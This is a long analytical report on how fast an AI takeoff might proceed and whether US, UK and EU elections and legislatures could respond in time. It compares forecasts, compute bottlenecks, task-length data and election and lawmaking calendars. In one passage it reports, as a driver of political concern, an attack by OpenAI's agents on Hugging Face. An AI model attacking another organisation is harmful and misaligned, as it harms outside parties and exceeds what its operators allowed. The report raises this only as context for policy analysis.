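If ρ is below zero and the number of chips stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise output above 0.7^(1/ρ). Six years' worth of progress might separate AI that matches top experts at AI research from a superintelligent researcher, and the last column below applies the ceiling to that progress.

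| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour | Time for six years' worth of progress at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 11 times | 6.5 months |
| −0.5 | 2 times | 3 years |
| −1 | 1.4 times | 4.2 years |

Kwa reports that the AI Futures Project's median value for ρ is −0.15, and that its plausible range includes zero, at which there is no ceiling. The weights here are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree that chips are a bottleneck can still disagree about whether an election would fall during a takeoff. A speed-up of 1.7 would exceed the ceiling in the bottom row, but it would not show whether the true ceiling is two or eleven.

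Chips also do more work as software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. An explosion with a fixed number of chips requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid gains in one can't make up for slow gains in the other. Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking on new tasks fast enough, but that efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate needed. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

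Data could be another bottleneck. The fastest scenarios assume that automated researchers will soon make AI learn as efficiently as people do, so that it needs little new data from the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, suggests that this will probably take fundamentally new methods. Companies can already generate useful practice material in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, but much other work can't be checked so easily. A superhuman AI researcher might therefore arrive quickly while top-expert-dominating AI, which has to match experts in virtually every field, takes years longer. But learning from less data is the kind of problem that superhuman researchers would work on, and it must be solvable, since people already do it.

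### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. OpenAI had just published data on how often its models completed research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long a person would need. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. From January to July, they could do tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and the result for July alone was about the same.

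Benchmarks had suggested far more. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks at the same reliability. Naam predicted about eleven hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using a rule of thumb that links the Epoch index to METR's results. *AI 2027* had forecast the same length for July 2026. Anthropic's figures showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

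Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* added newer data in November. With 80% reliability, AI could do tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and its tools sometimes fail. Extending METR's benchmark results with the Epoch index gave a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

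Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the field might finish up to ten times sooner. If that explains a factor of ten, a gap of about threefold remains. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that AI can do has doubled about every four months. At that rate, AI would close a threefold gap in about seven months and the full 33-fold gap in about 20. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close gaps of this size. The slow growth at OpenAI is better evidence for his view, because the gap will not close if the length of task that AI can do hardly grows.

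Fithian's statistical study of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), makes the slow growth harder to dismiss. It covers the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If research tasks at OpenAI followed the same pattern, a small improvement in its models should have taken them from 15 minutes to 30 quite quickly. It didn't, which suggests either that the models' research ability was improving slowly or that real research tasks get harder in a different way.

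Naam's data are better evidence of when takeoff might start than of how long it would last. An AI system that needs help every 15 minutes can't replace a research staff, though it can still make the staff faster, as METR found at Anthropic. Naam addresses the separate question of what would happen once AI no longer needed that help by estimating how strongly AI feeds back into AI research.

### How strong the feedback is

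People who argue about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun often mean different things by it. METR (2026) pointed out in July that some use the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength.

Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measures how strongly improvements in AI lead to further improvements by breaking the feedback loop into steps. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. In the simplest case, a strength of 0.5 means that a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the gains add up to 2%. At a strength of 0.9, they add up to 10%. At 1 or above, each gain is at least as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. Wu's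 rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale. He still expects very rapid progress, and superhuman performance in fields such as formal mathematics, where computers can check every answer. But he doubts that AI will run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

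His estimate and Tadepalli's 49% conflict less than they seem to. Naam judged the loop from data gathered while people still did or supervised most of the research. Tadepalli asked whether recent rates of improvement could sustain an explosion as AI takes on a growing share of the tasks. A loop can be weak now because people are still part of it, and become much stronger once they aren't. Any such forecast is a long extrapolation, because economists developed the underlying growth models for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold.

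The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a case based on cost in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). According to a summary by the blogger Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the one before. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

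An explosion is still possible even though ideas get harder to find, provided the difficulty rises slowly enough. At Davidson and Houlden's median value for *r*, 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 1.8 times as much research effort as the last but provides twice as much AI labour, so progress still speeds up.

Naam reports that Garicano and Imas also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration, though they left open how much was due to AI. METR, by contrast, attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Both findings could be partly right because, although METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

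Those who expect an explosion answer by pointing to AI's recent progress in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that one had now solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar because it too rewards persistence, wide reading and testable ideas. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, since AI works at about ten times human speed and doesn't stop at night. The comparison is weakest for experiments, because checking a proof takes far fewer chips than testing a new way of training a large model.

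### What METR's study changed

Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that METR's study strengthened some parts of the feedback loop more than others. He divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He measures capability by the Epoch index and labour by both quality and quantity.

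Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour better AI produces. Research labour at Anthropic rose quickly while the models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index. He would have expected that much extra labour to require much more progress, and he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to.

Limited computing power could still keep extra labour from producing a matching increase in total research effort. In the 12 November version of his analysis, Davidson wrote that the doubling at Anthropic ruled out strong bottleneck views, on which extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme of them. The evidence doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in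 larger models, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without ever-larger training runs. His estimate for this stage rose only slightly.

He also became a little more optimistic about how much capability a given amount of effort produces. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, which suggests that progress had become easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to revise this estimate more, because something else made progress faster, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. An explanation based on rising spending, such as Garicano and Imas's, would fall under that exception.

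Davidson concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought, but that the evidence "could still go either way". He is less confident than the AI Futures Project. He expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates after that. At that rate, six years' worth of progress would take two to three years, so a takeoff without an explosion could contain just one House election and no presidential election.

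The claim that AI progress hasn't accelerated is harder to defend since METR's study. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up and otherwise no change in pace, but the results from Anthropic's unreleased models contradict this. Naam agreed in November that Anthropic had sped up, though he attributed much of its gain to catching up with the leading developers.

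### Judgement and the limits of measurement

On 20 November, METR published new tests of how well public models can help with AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended.

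Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models continued to improve exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

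The models' failure to design a useful evaluation matters for takeoff speed because deciding what is worth testing is part of research taste. If AI continues to lack that taste, companies could automate most of their coding and still need people to direct the research. But METR tested public models, and the fastest gains at Anthropic came from models the public couldn't use. A score of zero also doesn't show how close the models came, because the count of useful evaluations would stay at zero until the first success, however quickly the models were improving.

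### Whether an explosion matters

Smith doubts that intelligence explosions are the right thing to argue about. He thinks ordinary progress is already so fast that AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. AI took about three years to go from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion.

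He also argues that slowing AI down would achieve little if an explosion is possible, because AI would still reach the threshold eventually. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He considers a complete halt unachievable and a delay of a few years "small potatoes" next to a catastrophe.

A few years matter more to a government with a fixed calendar, because a two-year delay adds a House election before the threshold, and a five-year delay adds at least two House elections and one presidential election. Smith's point about ordinary progress is more troubling for institutions. Even if no jump comes, AI could change greatly by the time a legislature that takes several years to respond has a law in effect.

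### Observations that would separate the views

Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty most. Tadepalli attributes 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs to how quickly AI gets more out of each unit of computing power, more than to all the other factors in his model combined. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power successive models need to do the same research task.

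The length of task that AI can complete inside companies is a clear test of Naam's view. If OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes doubled every four months, it would pass two hours by late 2027. If it stayed below half an hour, full automation would look distant, however well the models scored on benchmarks. OpenAI has published such figures month by month, and Google has released a single set. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

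The most informative test of the computing bottleneck would be a period when a company's AI labour kept growing but its supply of chips for experiments did not. If progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence against a low ceiling. It would also help to know whether gains on research benchmarks carry over to other valuable work, since Wu allows that AI might get better at the benchmarks and little else. Wu lists measurements that companies could feasibly share. Kwa suggests repeating randomised trials over time to measure how much AI speeds people up, and comparing older and newer models on the same work.

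Much of this evidence would take a year or more to collect. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If it is right, the results could arrive at about the same time as the event they were meant to predict.

### Estimates compared

The estimates below cover the time between different milestones. In 2023, Davidson gave a 50% chance of less than three years, and in 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance, but only Lifland's period extends to superintelligence.

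| Forecaster | Date | Start | End | Odds or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do 20% of AI research | AI can do all of it | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
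| Situational Awareness | 2024 | Human-level AI automates AI research | A decade of algorithmic progress | 1 year or less, no odds given |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | AI does all of a company's AI research | More than 3 years' worth of AI progress | 60% within 1 year, 40% within 4 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | AI does all of a company's AI research | More than 10 years' worth of AI progress | 20% within 1 year, 10% within 4 months |
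| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 25% to 50% of AI research automated, in January 2026 | 99% automated | Median date of 2032, no forecast of what follows |
| Naam | September 2026 | Fully autonomous self-improvement | Runaway superintelligence | Not expected without a major breakthrough, no odds given |
| Tadepalli | October 2026 | AI research with fixed chips and human staff | Self-sustaining acceleration | 49% that it occurs, no duration given |

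## How often voters get a say

Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last range from a few months to more than ten years, so a takeoff could span several American elections or none.

### The federal calendar

Federal general elections take place on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of every even-numbered year. Voters elect all 435 members of the House each time, along with about a third of the 100 senators, who serve six-year terms. At every second election they also choose a president. *Election Day* (2026), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives 7 November 2028 as the date of the next federal general election. Ballotpedia's *United States Senate elections, 2028* lists 34 Senate seats for that day, so voters could replace only about a third of the chamber.

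A midterm election, halfway through a president's term, changes Congress and leaves the president in office. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms of 3 November 2026, which will let them block parts of President Trump's legislative programme, investigate his administration and hold up his appointments, as Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* notes. But voters can replace Trump and the people who run his agencies only at a presidential election.

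The president has no power to move these dates. More than 100 statutes give presidents special powers in a national emergency, but none covers postponing or cancelling a presidential election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Postponing Federal Elections and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). No war or epidemic has changed the date of a presidential election. Congress could change the date by passing a law, but it couldn't put elections off indefinitely, because the Constitution requires voters to choose the House "every second year", according to the National Constitution Center's *Does the Constitution allow for a delayed presidential election*. Whether or not the November election takes place, the terms of the House and a third of the Senate end on 3 January, and the president's ends on 20 January.

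Those fixed terms also make it nearly useless to hold an election early. If Congress moved the 2028 election to June because of an AI crisis, the winners would still not take office until January, when their predecessors' terms end.

After an election, the wait is now 56 to 62 days for a new Congress and 73 to 79 days for a new president, depending on the date of Election Day. Both waits were much longer before the Twentieth Amendment of 1933. A new Congress normally first met 13 months after its election, according to the Heritage Foundation. Annenberg Classroom's *Twentieth Amendment (1933)* quotes Senator Robert Byrd recalling that a new president waited four months. Under the old calendar, a year-long takeoff could have started on election night and finished before the new members held their first regular session.

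During the wait, outgoing members, including those who lost their seats, keep all their powers. According to the National Constitution Center, critics of the old calendar complained that defeated legislators could still make laws without having to answer for them. The amendment shortened the wait but did not end it. If a takeoff reached its most dangerous stage in December 2028, the people in charge could include many whom voters had rejected a month earlier.

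Voters' choices also start to narrow well before November. Berks County's *Election Dates 2026-2032* lists Pennsylvania's 2028 primary, in which voters choose the parties' candidates, for 25 April, more than six months before the general election. If a takeoff began that summer, Pennsylvanians could respond in November only by choosing among candidates nominated before anyone knew about it.

### State and special elections

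States set the dates of their own elections. Many use the federal date for convenience, but a few vote in odd-numbered years. In November 2027, for example, Kentucky and Mississippi will elect governors and Virginia will elect a legislature. Many cities and school districts also hold elections on separate schedules.

These elections can change state law, and a state can regulate companies that do business there. But California, which matters most for AI because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there, doesn't vote in odd years. It was one of 36 states that elected governors in November 2026, according to Stony Brook University's *Why Midterms Matter*, and it won't elect another until 2030. Nearly all of those governors will serve four years, so a three-year takeoff that began in January 2027 would be over before most of them faced voters again.

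Odd-year elections may have more influence as a warning. A vote in Virginia can show members of Congress what their own voters might do a year later, even though it can't remove any of them from office.

Special elections fill seats that become vacant in the middle of a term. States held eleven of them for the House during the Congress of 2023 and 2024, on average 120 days after the vacancy arose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Vacancies* (2024). The waits ranged from 67 to 195 days. Some states leave a seat empty if it becomes vacant in the last six months of a term. Governors often have some discretion over the date, and one Florida seat stayed open for 287 days in 2021 and 2022.

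A special election normally changes one seat, which can matter a great deal when the House is closely divided, as it was before the 2026 midterms, when Republicans led 218 to 212. It will matter much less in the next Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate that Democrats will hold about 255 seats, so they would have to lose 38 to fall below a majority.

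Federal law provides for a large emergency election only when more than 100 House seats are vacant at once. Under a rule Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, states must then fill the seats within 49 days, unless an election for the seat is already coming up soon. The rule lets voters replace members who have died or left, but not remove sitting members whose policies they have come to oppose.

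### The chance of an election during a takeoff

For a takeoff that lasts *D* months and starts at a random time, dividing its length by the 24 months between elections gives:

*chance of a federal general election = D / 24, up to a maximum of 1*

Presidential elections are 48 months apart, so the chance of one is *D* / 48.

If the winners must also take office before the takeoff ends, the chances fall to (*D* − 2) / 24 for a new Congress and (*D* − 2.5) / 48 for a president.

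| Length of takeoff | Federal general election | New Congress elected and in office | Presidential election | President elected and in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 25% | 17% | 13% | 7% |
| 12 months | 50% | 42% | 25% | 20% |
| 24 months | 100% | 92% | 50% | 45% |
| 36 months | 100% | 100% | 75% | 70% |

The wait between winning an election and taking office matters most in short takeoffs. Counting only elections whose winners take office before the takeoff ends lowers the chance of including one by two-thirds for a three-month takeoff, but by only a sixth for a twelve-month one. A 36-month takeoff is certain to include at least one federal general election and has an even chance of including two, but it has a one-in-four chance of missing a presidential election.

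The columns for officials in office count only those elected after the takeoff has begun. If a takeoff started in December 2028, a new Congress and president would take office within weeks, but voters would have chosen them without knowing the takeoff was coming.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that voters recognise a takeoff on its first day. If voters need *N* months, the chance of a new Congress in office drops to (*D* − *N* − 2) / 24. The formula also counts any election as an opportunity to correct AI policy, even if voters care more about something else. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans in 2026. A faster and more visible takeoff would probably make AI matter more to voters, but they would still have to judge prices, war and AI with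 the same ballot.

The formula also treats *D* as independent of the calendar. But a government could stretch a takeoff across election day by slowing AI down beforehand, or could try to speed it up to present voters with a finished result.

### When the start is not random

The most doubtful assumption is that a takeoff is equally likely to start at any point in the election cycle. Someone who wanted to avoid voters would start one just after an election. The next election would then be almost 24 months away, and any shorter takeoff would end before it. Fixed election dates make this easy to plan because everyone knows them years ahead.

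A developer would still find it hard to time the start of automated research around an election. It can't control when automated researchers become good enough to use, and if it then held them back for months, it might lose its lead to a rival. Governments have less to lose from waiting. If a developer needed official permission, or computing power that a government controlled, officials could delay the start until after an election without giving the real reason. An incumbent might instead want an early start if rapid scientific progress or economic growth seemed likely to win votes.

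A forecaster may have good reason to expect the takeoff to start in a particular year, even if nobody deliberately chooses when it starts. The table below shows the chance that a federal general election falls during a takeoff that starts on a random day in 2027 or in 2028.

| Length of takeoff | Starts in 2027 | Starts in 2028 | Starts at a random point in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 50% | 25% |
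| 12 months | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| 18 months | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A twelve-month takeoff that starts in 2027 includes the 2028 election only if it starts after 7 November, and it always ends before the winners take office in January 2029. A twelve-month takeoff that starts in 2028 will probably include the election. The 2027 column applies to readers who agree with the AI Futures Project that a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, and who count the takeoff from that arrival.

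The simple formula works better for vague forecasts. Qureshi, also writing for 80,000 Hours, reports that some leading AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI begins to automate AI research in 2026 and a 60% chance that it does so by the end of 2028. That leaves 50% for 2027 and 2028, which together make up one full electoral cycle. If the 50% is spread evenly over those two years, the results for them match the random column. Moving most of it into either year would change the results a lot.

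### A takeoff that starts in July 2027

Suppose a takeoff begins on 1 July 2027, about 16 months before the next federal general election.

| Length | Ends | Elections it includes | New federal officials before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 October 2027 | No federal general election and no November state elections | None, except the winners of any special elections |
| 12 months | 1 July 2028 | State and local elections on 2 November 2027, and many presidential primaries in early 2028 | None, except the winners of any special elections |
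| 36 months | 1 July 2030 | All of the above, the federal general election on 7 November 2028, state and local elections on 6 November 2029, and many of the 2030 primaries | A new Congress on 3 January 2029 and a president on 20 January 2029 |

Special elections would add little in the three-month case. If a House seat became vacant on the first day and the state took the average 120 days to fill it, the election would come on 29 October, four weeks after the takeoff ended. At the fastest recent pace, it would come on 6 September, in time to change one vote out of 435.

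The twelve-month takeoff would end four months before the 2028 election. Nearly all the federal officials in charge would have been elected in 2026 or earlier, and the president in 2024. The primaries would take place in the later months of the takeoff, so voters' views on AI might determine whom the parties nominated, but any nominees who won would take office at least six months after the takeoff ended.

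The 36-month takeoff would give voters a real say, because the new Congress would take office with 18 months left. But the next federal general election, on 5 November 2030, would come four months after the takeoff ended. Voters who disliked how the officials elected in 2028 handled AI couldn't replace them in time.

If the twelve-month takeoff began a year later and ran from July 2028 to July 2029, it would include a presidential election in its fifth month. The winners would be in office for roughly its second half.

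Shortly after the midterms, Wiblin argued that the Congress elected in 2026, which will sit from January 2027 to January 2029, may serve during the two most important years there will ever be for AI. He cites growing evidence, including METR's study of Anthropic, that companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and he expects research to speed up greatly afterwards. If that is right, voters have already chosen the legislators who will deal with it, and people who want a different policy would have to persuade officials already in office.

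He thinks shocking events do this best. In his view, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to win support for action in Congress. He guesses that a major change in policy will take another event at least as alarming, and that the days and weeks after it could matter more than any others. He wants people to draft good legislation now because there won't be time to think carefully after such an event.

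Wiblin's conclusion depends on the forecast of an early start. If automated research arrives in 2029 or 2030, the Congress elected in 2026 will be one of several that had time to prepare, and a later one will be in office during the takeoff. But following his advice would do little harm if he is wrong about the date, because a well-drafted bill would still be useful in 2029.

Upcoming elections also affect how politicians act. Every House member who wants another term must face voters in November 2028. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, so House members would have a reason to respond to that view even during a takeoff that ended well before the vote. The pressure is weaker on the 66 senators whose seats aren't up that year. It is weakest on Trump, who can't run for a third term, though he may care whether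 his party keeps the presidency.

### Early elections in parliamentary systems

In Britain, an election could take place within weeks of a crisis. A prime minister can ask the king to dissolve Parliament at any time, and the vote takes place 25 working days after dissolution, according to the House of Commons Library's *Dissolution of Parliament*. If one party wins clearly, its leader normally becomes prime minister the next day. In a three-month takeoff, a British government could call an election in the first month, lose it and hand over power several weeks before the takeoff ended.

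The public can't force a UK general election, according to the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election*. Unless it is dissolved earlier, a Parliament lasts five years from its first meeting, and the next general election can be held as late as 15 August 2029. A monarch could in theory refuse a prime minister's request for an earlier election, for instance if someone else could govern with a working majority, but no monarch in modern times is known to have done so.

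Members of Parliament have more power than the public. If the House of Commons votes that it has no confidence in the government, the government is expected to resign or call an election. But a government with a large majority is unlikely to lose such a vote. Labour's working majority was almost 170 in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Burnham struggles to shake off early election rumours* (2026), so around 85 Labour members would have had to vote against the government to bring it down.

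A governing party can also replace its leader without consulting voters. Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, two years after the last general election, and became the seventh person to hold the office in a decade. A Labour challenger needs the support of 20% of the party's members of Parliament to start a contest. Britain could get a new prime minister during a short takeoff much more easily than the United States could get a new president, because presidents serve fixed terms, the rigidity that Linz criticized. The new prime minister might have different views on AI, but the public would have had no say in the choice.

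Burnham's first months in office show what goes into deciding when to call an election. Some people in Westminster thought he should call one while his rivals were weak, because a win would free him from Labour's 2024 promises on tax. Others pointed out that Labour's lead was small or non-existent, and that its opponents would accuse him of planning to raise taxes. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, had just received £72 million in donations, which gave Burnham a reason to hold the election before it could spend the money. In late September he ruled out an early vote and said the next election would be in 2029, despite reports that advisers were considering 2027, according to LBC's *Burnham rules out calling early general election despite Labour polling lead*.

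A prime minister who can choose the election date tends to gain from it. The Institute for Government cites research by Schleiter and Belu, who found an average bonus of 6% in vote share and 12% in seat share. During a takeoff, a prime minister would be tempted to call an election while new medicines or rising incomes made AI popular, and to wait if people were losing their jobs or were frightened. Voters could therefore wait longer for an election when they wanted a change of course.

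If British governments always waited the full five years to call an election, the chance of a general election during a takeoff that started at a random time and lasted *D* months would be about *D* / 60, or 20% for a twelve-month takeoff. Early elections raise the long-run figure by an amount that no one can calculate in advance. If a takeoff started in July 2027, British law would not require a general election in the first 12 months but would require one within 36 months.

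The European Parliament is elected every five years, and nobody can dissolve it to call an early vote. Voters last elected it on 6 to 9 June 2024, and the next election is due in the corresponding period of 2029. According to the European Parliament, national governments can move the election up to two months earlier or one month later, but only if they agree unanimously at least a year before the five-year term ends. The chance that a takeoff lasting *D* months and starting at a random time includes a European election is therefore very close to *D* / 60, which is 5% for three months, 20% for twelve and 60% for thirty-six.

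National governments, which must also approve most EU laws, face voters on their own calendars. Some of the people who make EU policy could therefore change during almost any takeoff of a year or more, though usually only a few at a time. The European Commission, which proposes the laws, changes much less often. After the June 2024 election, the new Commission took office on 1 December. If the wait is similar in 2029, the next Commission would take office about 29 months into a takeoff that began in July 2027.

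## How long legislatures take to pass a law

New legislators can question AI companies as soon as they take office. But they usually need a law to make the companies change, and companies often get months or years to comply after it passes.

### From bill to law in Congress

A bill normally goes to a committee, then to a vote of the whole House or Senate, and then through the same steps in the other chamber. It goes to the president only after both chambers have approved identical text. The process is "rarely predictable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and many bills don't follow the usual sequence.

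Most bills in the US Congress never become law. Members proposed 16,601 measures in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and 2% became law, according to *The work of the 116th Congress*, by the European Parliamentary Research Service. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, 3.3% of bills passed, according to Rogers (2025), who writes for a company that tracks legislation. A bill still pending when a Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again in the next one.

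The bills that survive tend to become law late in the two-year term. DeSilver, a writer at the Pew Research Center, found that 17 Congresses had passed an average of 13.4% of their laws by their first August recess, about seven months in. The website Legis1 reports that Congresses between 2003 and 2025 nearly doubled their totals after their first 534 days. If so, a typical Congress takes about 17 months to pass half of its laws.

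That figure is a reasonable guide to how long voters wait for a law, since the count starts when the members they elected take their seats. It doesn't show how long any one bill takes, because members introduce some bills late in the term, and others are new versions of bills that died years earlier.

Some laws pass early in a president's term. Five became law in the first 100 days of President Trump's second term, compared with 30 at the same point in his first, ten under Joe Biden and 14 under Barack Obama, according to a count by *Time* cited in Political Wire's *What Congress Got Done in Trump's First 100 Days* (2025). A new Congress could make an AI law one of its first few, but only if it put AI ahead of nearly all its other business.

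The Take It Down Act shows how long a law can take when almost nobody opposes it. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and passed it that December, but the House didn't vote before the Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to two in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Websites then had a year to set up their removal systems. The bill became law 11 months after it was first introduced, and its main requirement for companies took effect after 23 months.

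Congress can move much faster when it is frightened. The Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. So Congress might be able to pass a law even during a three-month takeoff, if an early event alarmed members enough and somebody had already drafted a bill.

### Sixty votes and a veto

A simple majority can pass most bills in the House, but no Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can delay it by threatening to keep talking, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes, and several days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate can skip this process by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents that.

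The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of each chamber agree, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Overrides rarely succeed, so Congress typically has to satisfy the president before it passes a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

These rules delay a bill with wide support by a few weeks at most, but they can hold up a disputed bill until an election changes who holds the deciding votes.

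### State calendars

State legislators are far more active on AI. They introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026, by Transformer's count. How quickly they can respond to an emergency depends partly on how often they meet.

California's legislature meets for most of the year, normally finishing at the end of August in even-numbered years and in mid-September in odd ones. Most new laws take effect on the following 1 January, so a bill introduced in February takes almost 11 months to come into force even if nobody objects. A two-thirds vote can bring an urgent law into force at once.

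The Texas legislature holds a regular session of up to 140 days every second year. The next runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and the one after that starts on 9 January 2029. An eighteen-month takeoff that began on 1 July 2027 would fall entirely between the two sessions, ending eight days before the second. The governor can call a special session of up to 30 days and decides what it will cover, but legislators can't call one. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also hold regular sessions only every second year.

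A legislature that seldom meets can still pass laws quickly. A Texas legislator filed HB 149 in March 2025, the governor signed it in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than ten months after it was filed. It forbids anyone to develop AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A bill that doesn't pass by the end of the session has to wait two years, which presumably pushes legislators to finish in time.

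Voters in many places can also make rules directly. On 3 November 2026 they approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But these votes follow the electoral calendar, and campaigners have to write the question months beforehand.

### AI laws so far

California needed two attempts to regulate the most advanced AI models. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it focused on the size and cost of models without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

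Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, about a year after his veto. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn about such risks. The new law left out the strictest parts of the earlier bill, its shutdown and audit requirements.

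New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 includes audits, which California dropped, but they don't begin until 2028. A six-month takeoff that started in July 2027 would end before the first audit.

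The European Union has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and national governments approved the final text in the spring of 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI. For "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, it requires companies to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would rely on weren't ready, so the EU postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027.

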